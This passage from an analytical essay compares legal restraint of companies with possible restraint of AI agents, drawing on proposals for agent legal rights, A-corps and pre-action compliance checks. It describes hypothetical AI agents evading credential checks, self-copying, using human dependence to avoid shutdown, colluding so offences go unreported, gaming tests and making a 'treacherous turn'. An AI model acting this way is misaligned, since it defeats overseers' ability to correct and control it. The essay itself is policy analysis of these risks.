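Enforcers have the most power over a company when they control something it needs, such as a ship's access to a port. AI agents need computing power and often payment services. But they have no legal right to trade, so a court can't threaten to take that right away. Kolt expects agents to use contracts and courts on their users' behalf anyway, sometimes by hiring people to act for them. Rights like those Salib and Goldstein propose would give agents a larger stake in the legal system.

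People would also need to have something worth buying, and Salib and Goldstein argue from comparative advantage that they would. An AI system that could earn $1,000 an hour designing drugs would lose money by spending an hour on a job that a person would do for $30. Salib and Goldstein accept that people could lose this advantage, and that contract rights would then do little good. They would also deny AI systems any right to copy themselves freely, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private, because each could upset the balance of power.

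Arbel and colleagues want the law to make businesses check an agent's credentials before dealing with it, and they cite banks' identity checks as a model. The experiments with shell companies suggest such checks can be unreliable. A digital check depends less on a clerk's care, but it shows only who registered the A-corp, not who controls it. An agent might also avoid the businesses that make the checks. Blycha and colleagues warn that AI models may soon be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre.

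People's dependence on an AI agent can also protect it. If a hospital couldn't treat patients without a particular AI system, officials might hesitate to switch it off, as they hesitated to convict HSBC.

Legal rights also bring political influence. Kolt points out that companies have used their legal rights to shape the law, sometimes against the public interest, and that AI agents could do the same. Arbel and colleagues reply that people would keep the vote and could tax or restrict A-corps. That is only partly reassuring, because companies can't vote either, yet politically connected ones get lower penalties.

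### Insiders who refuse or report

Employees sometimes refuse illegal orders or report them, which makes a company easier to restrain. Employees uncovered more of the frauds at large American companies than the SEC did. Arbital argues that even a tobacco company is made up of people who would balk at some plans, and that a company rarely pursues an aim against the personal interests of everyone in it.

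Copies of an AI system that share one goal might lack this internal resistance entirely, since Arbital predicts that they would coordinate perfectly. The A-corp could make the problem worse, because its managers would give the most authority to agents that shared their goals and the least to agents likely to object or inform on them. An A-corp's coherence could therefore make its offences harder to discover, even though it also makes the A-corp easier to punish.

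Developers might be able to make agents less willing to break the law. Kolt discusses designing agents that treat the law as binding in itself, as the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart thought members of a working legal system do. Such an agent would refuse an illegal instruction without calculating the fine, much like the people with strong moral objections in Paternoster and Simpson's experiment. Kolt considers it an open question whether anyone can build such agents, partly because AI agents tend to find shortcuts that satisfy a test without meeting its purpose. He also describes using AI systems to check one another's compliance, which could replace some of what whistleblowers do if the systems didn't collude.

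### Human speed

Companies and the officials who regulate them both work at human speed, yet the officials often act late. The European Commission opened its Digital Markets Act case on Google's search results in March 2024 and didn't decide it until July 2026. DuPont made its largest payments decades after its managers chose to keep using C8. An AI agent can complete thousands of transactions before an official opens a case.

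Delay also weakens the penalty. A judgment that comes three years after an agent finished an afternoon's work matters only if the agent's goals still depend on something the court can take. A long-lived A-corp would help but wouldn't stop the harm.

Blycha and colleagues propose that software check each of an agent's acts against machine-readable legal rules before the agent carries it out, and that the responsible person be able to cancel the agent's authority at once. This is closer to closing a leaking chemical tank than to fining its owner afterwards. It may suit agents better than deterrence, provided that they can't bypass the check and the rules match the law.

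Kolt sees a danger in going much further, because AI systems that caught every minor offence could make it almost impossible to resist an unjust law or test it in court. They would also give enormous power to the companies or governments that controlled them.

### Two readings of the record

On the more hopeful reading, law can restrain actors stronger than the people it protects. Companies and governments keep most of their contracts and obey most court rulings, though they also commit many offences and the largest companies often get easier terms. Enforcers needed control over something the target wanted, such as a market or a subsidy, but didn't have to be stronger in every respect. AI agents that owned property and traded with people could become part of the same system. Arbel and colleagues add that if many A-corps profited from peaceful trade, they would have reason to help stop one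 that turned violent.

The opposing reading is that the restraint credited to the law comes mainly from people and rivals. Arbital stresses that companies operate among governments and other companies as large as themselves, all run by humans who think at the same speed. The United States had no such equal when it ignored the Nicaragua ruling and imposed sanctions on the International Criminal Court. States have also fought two world wars, so being as safe as a state is a low standard for AI agents.

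An AI agent might also obey the law only while it was too weak to do otherwise. AI researchers call the point at which it stops obeying a "treacherous turn". Years of compliance wouldn't reveal whether one was coming. Arbel and colleagues reply that A-corps would weaken the motive to rebel by keeping agents' resources where authorities could see and seize them, and by making obedience more rewarding. They don't think this solves the whole problem.

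The historical record can't show which of these readings is right, because humans staffed every company and government in it, leaving no organisation without them for comparison. The strength of rivals does vary, but the evidence on its effect is mixed. Studies of sanctions find no systematic effect of relative power, yet the strongest states have defied courts on matters they considered vital. The hopeful reading is most plausible for agents that have assets to lose, face many rivals of similar strength and still depend on people, and has much less support for agents that can copy themselves at will and get what they need without trading.
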